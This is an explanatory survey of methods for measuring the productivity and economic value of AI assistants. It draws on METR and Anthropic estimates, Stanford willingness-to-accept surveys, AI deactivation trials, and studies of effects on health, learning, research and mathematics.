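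METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. The image comes from Cunningham (2026). *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota while other cars stay at their old prices. A Toyota driver who switches gets a nicer car, but she doesn't gain the full difference in price, because she would never have paid it. Cunningham's example is a literature review that takes him five minutes a day with ChatGPT and would take eight hours by hand. If the review counts as eight hours of work, he does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day.

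Either he or Whitfill also began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier models had already cut the effort, but not enough for him to think it worthwhile. Each app would once have taken months, but he built essentially none before then, which suggests that he didn't value them much.

Cadillac tasks seem to be common, though nobody has measured how common. Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including interactive dashboards, documentation, testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Similarly, 8.6% of the tasks in Claude Code logs were small repairs to things that annoyed people but that they would typically have put off.

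The 27% allows a rough correction. Suppose the staff's work with Claude took 25 hours and would have taken 100 by hand, a factor of 4, and that 27 of those 100 hours were extra work. At the same speedup, the extra work took about 7 hours with Claude. People thought it worth at least that, so its value lies between 7 and 27 hours. If the rest was worth the 73 hours it would have taken by hand, all the work was worth between 80 and 100 hours, and the factor for value lies between 80 / 25 = 3.2 and 100 / 25 = 4. With extra work on that scale, the gain would still be large. However, the 27% is a guess by people who build the product, and Anthropic didn't ask how much the extra work was worth.

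### When new work is worth more

Some of the new tasks are probably the valuable ones. METR's survey researchers note that speed measures can miss ways in which AI makes higher-value work possible. One Anthropic engineer who normally works on back-end software built a complex interface with Claude and said he could not have done it himself. There is no good estimate of how long it would have taken him by hand, so the new-task uplift has no definite value and sets no upper limit. Another engineer said that several weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising had shrunk to a session of a couple of hours with colleagues. Getting the right answer weeks sooner may be worth more than the hours saved.

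In March 2026, Anthropic found from usage data that experienced users bring Claude higher-value tasks than newcomers do. It also found that the average Claude.ai conversation had moved to slightly lower-wage work as people found more uses for Claude, though wages are a crude guide to the value of personal tasks.

People may also divide their time badly. METR notes that they do it according to the speed-up they think they get from AI, and the developers in its first trial thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. People may also use AI when it slows them down because they want to learn it or find it more fun. Suppose the engineer in the first example enjoys writing documents with AI, although it doesn't help her write them faster, and spends six of her eight hours on them. She finishes six documents and four pull requests.

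| | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 / 6 hours = 33% |
| New tasks | 10 / 8 hours = 25% |
| Value | √24 / √16 = 22% |

The order is now reversed, and value has risen by less than either of the others. The upper limit still holds because it depends only on her having chosen well before AI, but the lower limit fails because it depends on her choosing well afterwards. A manager who finds that AI speeds up a team's old work by a third therefore can't assume that the team's output is worth a third more.

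Cunningham suggests finding out how much people value their new tasks by asking which tasks they would choose with AI and which without, or by deliberately slowing the tool down and seeing which tasks they drop. The delay could be a wait or a puzzle before each request. A task that people drop when it takes one more minute was worth little more than the time it took. Varying the delay would trace out the demand curve, and a company that runs its own assistant could do this cheaply.

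### Hulten's theorem

Economists can't trace a demand curve for every task in an economy, so they use a shortcut named after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. They multiply a small improvement in a task's speed by the task's share of total time or cost to estimate the rise in total output. If work that fills 10% of the day gets 1% faster, output rises by about 0.1%.

A fivefold speed-up is not slight, but one can treat it as a long series of small ones. If the task keeps the same share of people's time throughout, the small gains add up to

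log change in output = s × ln(β)

where s is the share and β the speed factor. Keeping the share constant means that when a task gets 1% quicker, people do about 1% more of it. METR's engineer behaves this way, since she always gives half of her day to pull requests. For her the formula gives 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35, and e^0.35 is 1.41, which is exactly her 41% uplift in value.

METR used the formula to summarise an estimate that Anthropic had made from Claude conversations. People regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of US work, weighted by wages, and the estimated time saving of 80% is a speed factor of 5. So

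0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.177

which METR describes as a gain of around 17%.

METR thinks this is too high. The 11% covers broad groups of tasks, such as preparing invoices, reports, memos and letters, while the fivefold speed-up comes from particular requests, such as drafting a memo from a set of notes. People bring Claude the parts of each group that it speeds up most, and they may do more of those parts now that they are quick. If the fivefold speed-up applied to only a quarter of the time in each group, the gain would be 0.11 × 0.25 × 1.61, or about 4%. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it can't be worked out from the conversations because they contain only the work that people brought to Claude.

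### Anthropic's estimate for the economy

Anthropic's own calculation, published in November 2025, worked task by task.

1. For each occupation, Anthropic took a list of tasks from O*NET, a US government database of jobs, and had Claude estimate how workers divide their time among them. Claude put programmers' share for writing and maintaining code at 23%, for example.
2. It calculated the logarithm of the speed factor for each task that appeared in the conversations, and assigned a gain of zero to every other task.
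3. It multiplied each gain by the task's share of the occupation's time and the occupation's share of all US wages, then added everything up.
4. It spread the total over ten years, on the assumption that the whole economy would adopt AI in that time and that businesses would invest more as productivity rose.

The result was 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, which would double the rate since 2019. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain. METR's shortcut gives the same growth rate, since 0.177 over ten years is about 1.8 points a year.

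In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points a year, but this is weak confirmation. The larger sample contained many rare tasks, and the estimate depended on how many conversations a task needed to be counted. Anthropic set the minimum at 200 because that reproduced the earlier result. A minimum of 15 would have given about 5 points a year.

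Claude often fails, so in the same report Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by Claude's estimated success rate on it. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 with data from Claude.ai, roughly in line with the 67% success rate there, and to 1.0 with data from businesses using the API.

That correction is lenient because it ignores the time spent on failed attempts. If people redo the failed third of their tasks themselves, the 80% time saving shrinks to 47%, and they work only 1.9 times as fast instead of 5 times. The logarithm of 1.9 is about 40% of the logarithm of 5, so the 1.8 points would shrink to about 0.7. Anthropic defends its method by arguing that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task where it works.

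All these figures assume that models stay as good as they were in November 2025, but models have improved a great deal since then. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), also published by Anthropic, gives scenarios in which US output in January 2030 would be $33.56 trillion without AI, and $34.10 trillion, $36.34 trillion or $44.44 trillion with a modest, substantial or extreme effect from AI. Those are gains of about 2%, 8% and 32%, a range that includes almost any forecast.

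### Slow steps

Multiplying by shares of time also hides how much a few slow steps can hold back the rest. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector, who can write reports faster with AI but still has to drive to each house and look at it. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor β, and the person needs the same mix of tasks as before, then

speed factor for the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/β)

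However fast AI gets, this can't exceed 1 / (1 − s). The table shows the increase in output.

| Share of time that AI speeds up | 2 times as fast | 5 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 257% | 900% |

An inspector who spends a quarter of his day on reports gains 25% from a tool that writes them five times as fast, and only 8 percentage points more from one that writes them instantly. The 33% and 67% in the 50% row are the same as the old-task uplifts of METR's engineer, because the formula is another way of writing the uplift on old tasks.

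Slow steps limit people less when they can shift their effort between tasks. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution. At 0, a person, like the inspector, needs every task in fixed proportions. At 1, the share of time on each task stays constant, as in Hulten's formula. Above 1, people move their time towards whatever AI speeds up. Cunningham calculated the gain from a fivefold speed-up on tasks that used to fill 10% of someone's time.

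| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% |
| 1 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 400% |

The bottom row describes someone who can drop everything else and do only the fast task. A copywriter with unlimited orders might come close to that, but a teacher would not, because they still have to teach the class after planning lessons faster.

Anthropic tried different elasticities for the tasks within each occupation. At 0.5, its estimate fell from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9, and also allowing for failed tasks brought it to 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. At 1.5, with no allowance for failures, it rose to between 2.2 and 2.6. The estimate therefore depends more on the elasticity than on the correction for failed tasks.

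Experts disagree about how easily one task can substitute for another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists three models of AI-driven growth that set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, so slow tasks limit the gains from faster ones. But those values come from estimates of how whole economies substitute machines for workers, which may be a poor guide to how one person divides a day. Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up work people can swap for other work. He also doubts that a single elasticity can describe a large speed-up, since people might ignore a task until it takes very little time and then do a lot of it.

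Kwa also uses the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, from which he estimated researchers' gains, to judge the elasticity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled. With an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would mean that AI had made coding about 114 times as fast and that researchers now spent 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

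This depends on the extra code being as useful, line for line, as the old code. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, so some of the increase may be wordiness. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate of the increase in each researcher's output from 2.3–2.7 times to 1.8–2.1 times. Some of the remaining increase may come from Cadillac tasks, such as a tool Kwa's colleagues had AI write to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other.

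Researchers who produce much more can still be limited by a bottleneck elsewhere in the company. AI research, for example, also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when people write code faster. Kwa uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, and calculates that making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make the company's research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast.

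## Putting a money value on access

Economists can value an assistant by asking users how much money would make up for losing it. The answer covers whatever users get from the assistant, such as a quicker tax return or an entertaining conversation, so economists don't need to track what people do with the hours it saves.

### Consumer surplus

This approach measures consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For example, someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and buys them for $70 gains $30 (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*).

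GDP counts what people pay for a product but not the value they get beyond that price, so it counts almost nothing for a free product. The information sector's share of US GDP was about 4 to 5% in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier, although people had gained search engines, online maps and Wikipedia in between. GDP can even fall when readers replace a printed encyclopedia with a better free one.

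Researchers could ask users what they would pay for an assistant, but people who already have a product for free aren't used to paying for it, and some give a low figure in protest. Economists therefore ask about willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up access. Yang and colleagues asked about willingness to pay for LifeVal because nobody yet has the flawless assistant they described, so nobody could give it up. Willingness to accept is usually higher than willingness to pay, so valuations from the two questions aren't comparable.

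### The Stanford survey

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked this question of US adults who used generative AI, 1,491 of them in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

1. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500, and said whether they would give up AI tools for a month in exchange.
2. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If p is the payment, m the median and b a number that sets how quickly acceptance rises with the payment, then

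share who accept = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^b)

3. The median, m, is the payment that half of users would accept.
4. The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse, from $0 to $500. Each extra dollar adds the share of users who would still say no. If 30% would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 30 cents to the mean.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
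| Median per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last figure is $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12. The researchers' online tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, explains why subscription fees don't need to be subtracted. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant worth $70 to her saves the fee by giving it up, so she should accept $50 to do so, which is already net of the fee. But a respondent who has already paid for the month may not think of that saving.

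### Who gets the value

The mean is almost 11 times the median because a minority of users want very large payments to give up AI. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* lists the share of users who chose to keep AI at each price in the survey that produced the $98 mean.

| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

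About 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for one dollar. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of $98 under the curve, and the 27.5% of users who would refuse $150 account for about 93% of it. A vendor could correctly advertise that users value AI at an average of $124 a month, but few users value it at close to that amount.

Heavy users probably make up much of the minority. In the 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median valuation was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, and about $9 higher for people who used AI at work. Someone who asks an occasional question can go back to a search engine without losing much.

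In 2026, 12% of people turned down even $500. The calculation treats them as if they wanted exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they wanted $1,000 on average, the mean would be about $184.50 and the yearly total $255 billion. Some of them may have refused on principle or distrusted the offer, which would make the $172 billion total too high. If the offers were spread evenly, about 270 people saw each one, so nearly half of that total depends on the answers of only about 33 people.

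The researchers compare that total with an estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on generative AI in 2025, and they conclude that users keep most of the benefit. The comparison somewhat overstates the users' share, because nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs and the $14.2 billion leaves out what businesses pay.

### How fast it grew

The paper reports that consumer surplus rose by almost 50% in under a year, but the two surveys don't seem to be fully comparable. The paper lists offers of up to $500, while the highest offer in Collis's data for the first survey is $400. His slides date that survey to the end of 2024 and the paper dates it to July 2025, but the shares in the slides reproduce the paper's 2025 mean and median almost exactly. In 2026, 12% of people refused $500, so the range from $400 to $500 adds at least $12 to that year's mean. With a $400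 cap in both years, the mean would have risen by at most 15% instead of 27%.

The 2025 total is also based on too few users, because it multiplies the July valuation by the share of adults who used generative AI in February 2025, 48%. Using the August share, 55%, would make the 2025 total about $133 billion. With both changes, growth would be roughly 17%. The rise in the median doesn't depend on the cap or the number of users, so it is better evidence that typical users came to value AI more.

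A third survey, in July 2026, put consumer surplus at $183 billion a year, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The tracker reports this as a 58% rise in a year, but the rise is measured from the same low figure for 2025. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so all the growth since March came from new users. Late adopters may value AI less than early ones, which would lower the average even if no one's own valuation changed.

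### Problems with the question

These surveys asked hypothetical questions, so nobody had to give up anything. Hypothetical answers can be too high or too low. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high when real money and access were at stake. If the same ratio held for AI, the 2026 median would be about $40, but nobody has tested this.

The wording may also have confused people. The paper describes the offer as giving up all AI tools, but the printed questionnaire has "any AI tool". Someone who read that as giving up only one assistant would have accepted a much smaller payment.

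The respondents were paid participants from Prolific. They may use AI more than other Americans, but they may also be more willing to give up an app for $20. The researchers use outside data for the number of users, which corrects for the first problem but not the second.

The price one person puts on access also leaves out effects on everyone else. An assistant that helps a tax filer hide income is worth money to him but costs other taxpayers. Individual prices reflect competition too, because each respondent imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it. Some of the compensation a student or job applicant would want is for falling behind others. That part would disappear if everyone lost access together, so adding up individual prices may overstate what users would lose as a group.

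The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't show which assistant is worth most, because the payment it offered was for giving up AI tools in general. It found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A vendor can't claim a share of the $172 billion in proportion to its users, because most of them could switch to a rival, and respondents used 2.6 AI products on average. To value one assistant, researchers would have to ask what payment people would accept to lose it while keeping the others. That amount would probably be much smaller.

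### Making the offer real

Researchers can avoid relying on hypothetical answers by carrying out some of the choices people make. In the 2019 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. The researchers told respondents that they would carry out one choice in every 200, and they paid only after checking that the person had stayed away. Since any answer might count, respondents had a reason to be honest. The median amount users required was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

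In the same experiment, users wanted 2.7 times as much money to give up Facebook for two weeks as for one week, and 4.5 times as much for a month. If AI assistants follow the same pattern, multiplying a monthly price by 12 understates what people would want for a year without them.

*PRISM-X* (2026) used real stakes with AI, but participants were buying access instead of selling it. They talked to four assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked an assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide got access at that cost. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. If it costs £2, someone who values it at £3 gains £1 by bidding £3 and nothing by bidding £1. Someone who values it at £1 but bids £3 pays £2 and loses £1. Unlike the Stanford survey, this design gives a separate value for each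 assistant.

### Experiments that take AI away

Researchers have also paid people to stop using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for 14 days or one day, and paid them at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Of those in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

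The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended. They also met more people in person. Some had asked friends, family or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT. Neither their working hours nor their emotional state changed significantly. The trial didn't measure how much work people finished, so they may have got less done in the same hours.

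The loneliness result exposes a weakness of willingness to accept. A user who names a price for giving up her assistant is unlikely to lower it for loneliness that she doesn't know the assistant causes. If the assistant also keeps her from asking a colleague for help, her price may overstate how much better off it makes her.

The trial doesn't put a price on access, because everyone received the same offer and only people willing to take it could join. The payment works out to about $174 a month. In Collis's data, more than a quarter of users would refuse $150, and they account for nearly all the measured value. The trial therefore probably left out many of the people who gain most from AI, and its results may not apply to them.

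Smaller studies can show what people miss when they lose access. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants put off tasks until the study ended, accepted lower quality in their writing and often underestimated how long work would take. They also felt more ownership of what they made, and two of them found human help more useful than AI. One participant said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

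Her remark suggests that how much people would want to be paid to give up AI depends on when researchers ask. A tax filer might want $100 to give up her assistant in early April and nothing in July. The length of the ban may matter too. People can postpone work during a short ban but not a long one, which may be why Facebook users wanted more than twice as much for two weeks as for one. Over a longer period, people might learn to manage without AI, and the amount they want per month could fall again.

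No published study of AI assistants has offered people random amounts to give up access and then withdrawn it from those who accepted, though this would be cheap to do. If researchers carried out the choices of one in 200 of the 1,908 respondents in the 2026 survey, they would have to block AI for at most about ten people. Even if all ten had accepted $500, the payments would total $5,000.

### What technical workers would give up

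In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For an engineer earning $150,000 a year, that is about $3,600, or 29 times the Stanford mean. METR's respondents use AI much more than the general public, and METR did not cap their answers at $500.

The 29% does fit some of their other answers. On one of METR's three questions, the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 times as valuable. Without AI they would produce 1/1.4, or 71%, of that value, a loss of 29%. If their pay depended entirely on the value of their work, they should be willing to give up about that share of it.

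METR calls this evidence weak mainly because few people are paid according to how much they get done. When an employee gets more done with AI, her employer gets most of the benefit, so the amount she would pay for the tool may be a poor measure of its value. METR also had to estimate salaries, using Claude Opus 4.6 to guess each person's base pay from their employer and location. Answers varied widely, and some people offered more than their entire estimated wage. A highly paid engineer may also give up a month's pay more readily than someone who needs it for rent.

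METR suggests three improvements. Researchers could actually take away some respondents' AI for a month, as in the Facebook experiment. They could ask what other work tools are worth, since someone who says she would also give up 29% of her salary to keep her calendar is probably not answering carefully. And they could ask employers, who receive most of the benefit, how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools. At a tax firm, that question should go to the partners as well as the preparers, and it should specify whether the month without AI is in tax season, such as March, or outside it, such as July.

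## Following the benefit into health, learning and research

The price people put on an assistant can reflect only the effects they know about. A patient can't tell whether a better diagnosis prevented a second illness, and a student may not notice that he learned less because the assistant did the thinking for him. To find such effects, researchers have to choose an outcome, wait long enough to observe it, and compare people who had the assistant with people who didn't.

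### Choosing an outcome and a stand-in

An evaluator can choose which outcome to measure by asking what each result is for until they reach something the user wants for its own sake. A clinician wants the right diagnosis to choose a treatment, and chooses the treatment to make the patient well. Recovery matters more than the diagnosis, but it takes longer to observe and depends on more things besides the assistant, so a trial that measures recovery has to be larger.

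The right waiting time depends on the outcome. A chest infection usually clears within weeks, while a missed cancer can take years to show. Because long trials are slow and lose participants, researchers often measure an intermediate result that comes sooner. It is related to the outcome as follows:

effect on outcome = (effect on intermediate result × change in outcome per unit of that result) + effect by other routes

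An intermediate result is a good stand-in for the final outcome if earlier trials have established how much the outcome changes with it, and if the assistant has little effect on the outcome by other routes. A correlation between the two isn't enough. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

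### Health

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues at Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 of Penda's primary care clinics in Nairobi. They randomly gave some clinicians AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checked the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a safety concern the clinician had to read.

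Independent doctors then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits. Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because the reviewers worked from written records and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to fill in missing details.

The effect on patients' recovery was less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the sample-size rule for online experiments, detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes about 26,000 patients in each group, which is more than the study had, and assigning the tool by clinician increases that number.

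The study therefore can't rule out a benefit of about the expected size. If one treatment error in 14 left a patient still unwell at follow-up, 7 fewer errors per 100 visits would mean about one fewer unwell patient per 200 visits. That rate is plausible because many common illnesses clear up whatever the treatment. But the study is poor evidence that fewer errors lead to better recovery, and a clinic that needs to know should follow up the patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous, such as infants with a fever.

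The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden followed patients for longer, but its AI read images rather than answering questions. Gommers and colleagues reported on the trial in *The Lancet* in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading of their scans by two radiologists or to a system that scored each scan and sent most of them to only one radiologist. Earlier results had shown that the AI-supported reading found more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

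Finding more cancers is an unreliable measure of whether screening helps patients, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues instead counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. Over two years there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial showed that the AI wasn't much worse than a second radiologist but not that it was better. Interval cancers are also a stand-in for deaths, which would take many more years to count.

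### Learning

In a Turkish high school, the intermediate result and the outcome moved in opposite directions, whereas in health they had moved in the same direction. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungur and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed the material, the students practised, and then they sat an exam with no aids. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their notes and textbook, with a chat assistant based on GPT-4, or with a tutor based on the same model.

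| Practised with | Practice score, compared with notes and textbook | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes, and hints written by teachers, and they told the model not to give the answer away. These instructions avoided the harm but produced no measurable gain in learning, even though practice scores more than doubled. Practice scores were a poor measure of learning for both versions. A survey would not have revealed the problem, since students who had used the chat assistant didn't think they had learned less.

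The exam came immediately after practice, so the trial doesn't show what students remembered later. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right, against 68.5% for the others. Shen and Tamkin found a similar gap in a 2026 trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI assistant while learning scored 50% on a quiz taken soon afterwards without it, against 67% for those who had coded by hand.

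Tests given after minutes and after weeks both showed losses, so an early unaided test may be a fair substitute for a later one in measuring lasting learning. But the evidence comes from different people learning different things, and a trial that gave both tests to the same students would be a better check.

Unaided test scores aren't always the right outcome to measure. A trainee tax preparer who will have an assistant throughout her career doesn't need to calculate depreciation from memory, but she does need to notice when the assistant gets it wrong. On a better exam, she would look for errors in a set of finished returns, some of which are correct.

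### Projects and papers

Scientific progress can't be measured with a test, so researchers studying whether AI speeds it up usually count projects, papers or solved problems, and the answer can depend on which they count. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers recruited social scientists who didn't yet use coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Half a year later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted more papers to journals or posted more online.

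Six months is short for social science, where a paper often takes years, so the projects may still turn into papers. AI may also make projects easier to start but no easier to finish. Following the projects for another year or two would distinguish these explanations.

The trial was also a weak test of what AI can do, because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 42% of the group with Claude Code used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. If access led ten more people in every hundred to use AI, and each of them then wrote 50% more papers, the whole group would write only 5% more, which a trial of this size would probably miss.

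The results looked much better among people who chose on their own to use coding agents. They produced more research than people who hadn't adopted agents, and a model judge scored their work higher. But productive researchers may be quicker to try new tools, so this comparison has the selection effect that the trial was meant to remove.

Even a clear rise in the number of papers wouldn't necessarily mean more progress. In an earlier survey of 1,260 social scientists, Anthropic warned that coding agents could worsen congestion in the scholarly record. If the same reviewers and readers have twice as many papers to get through, they may take longer to find important results.

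Researchers' use of AI is also a poor guide to where it helps most. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery: How researchers use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, although Anthropic estimated that it takes 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results than data analysis.

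Anthropic also modelled how this could affect research output. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI abilities and increase 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. The researchers present these as scenarios based on their assumptions, not as forecasts. If the physical steps strictly limited output, a 15- to 16-fold ceiling would mean that they make up only 6% or 7% of the work, and few laboratory sciences could have a share that low.

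Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The reason they gave most often was faster completion of tasks. Liao and colleagues caution that slow steps elsewhere could still hold science back.

### Solved problems in mathematics

Progress is easier to count in mathematics than in most sciences, because a problem is either open or solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

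Ranking problems by mentions is a good design because it prevents anyone from choosing an easy list afterwards. A count of whatever has been solved is easier to inflate. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks them down.

| | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 4,000 | 100% |
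| In the release | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |

Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about 17 times that, or $1,700 to $17,000. That is still far less than it costs to employ a mathematician for a year. Within days OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics.

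Lists of open problems have their own errors. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved on the site, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing. Counting problems by when they were solved would therefore give a different result from counting them by when the site marked them as solved.

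Mathematicians also disagree about whether a solution is the outcome they want. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes William Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a middle position in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, and didn't expect anyone to deploy the very slightly faster Fourier transform among them. But he was confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas could do new things with them, some of practical value.

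If Aaronson is right, the number of solutions is a reasonable stand-in for progress only as long as people, or AI systems, use them. One could test this by taking a random sample of the AI solutions and a matched sample of human ones, then counting after two or three years how often later work relies on the method and not just on the fact that the problem is solved.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

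AI companies look for the same kind of acceleration in their own research, where code is the easiest output to count. In July 2026 Kwa derived his estimate of researchers' total output from an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The simplest version of his calculation has three steps.

1. Before AI, researchers spent a share β of their time coding, which Kwa sets at half.
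2. Their output is (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β), and AI speeds up only the coding.
3. If code rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same, uplift is U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

This version assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code. Kwa then let them move their time, using the elasticity of substitution, σ, between coding and other work. If AI makes coding g times as fast and researchers choose their hours well,

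M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

| Elasticity | Coding speed factor | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is almost the same whether or not coding can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If it can't, researchers must have become very fast at coding to produce eight times as much code, and that frees hours for everything else. If it can, they have moved hours into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The near-perfect balance is partly luck, since it is closest when M is about 7.4 and gets worse further from that value.

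The estimate is much more sensitive to β. If coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, uplift would be 1.9 instead of 2.8, and if it took 70%, uplift would be 4.3. Uplift would be 2 if coding took exactly one third of their time, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa chose 50% because it was about the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. Anthropic could replace the guess with its own records of how staff spent their time.

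Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR doubt that the new code is worth as much as the old. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the remaining code is barely useful, the eightfold rise shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6. Staff may also merge more code because managers and journalists notice how much they merge, which would be another case of Goodhart's law.

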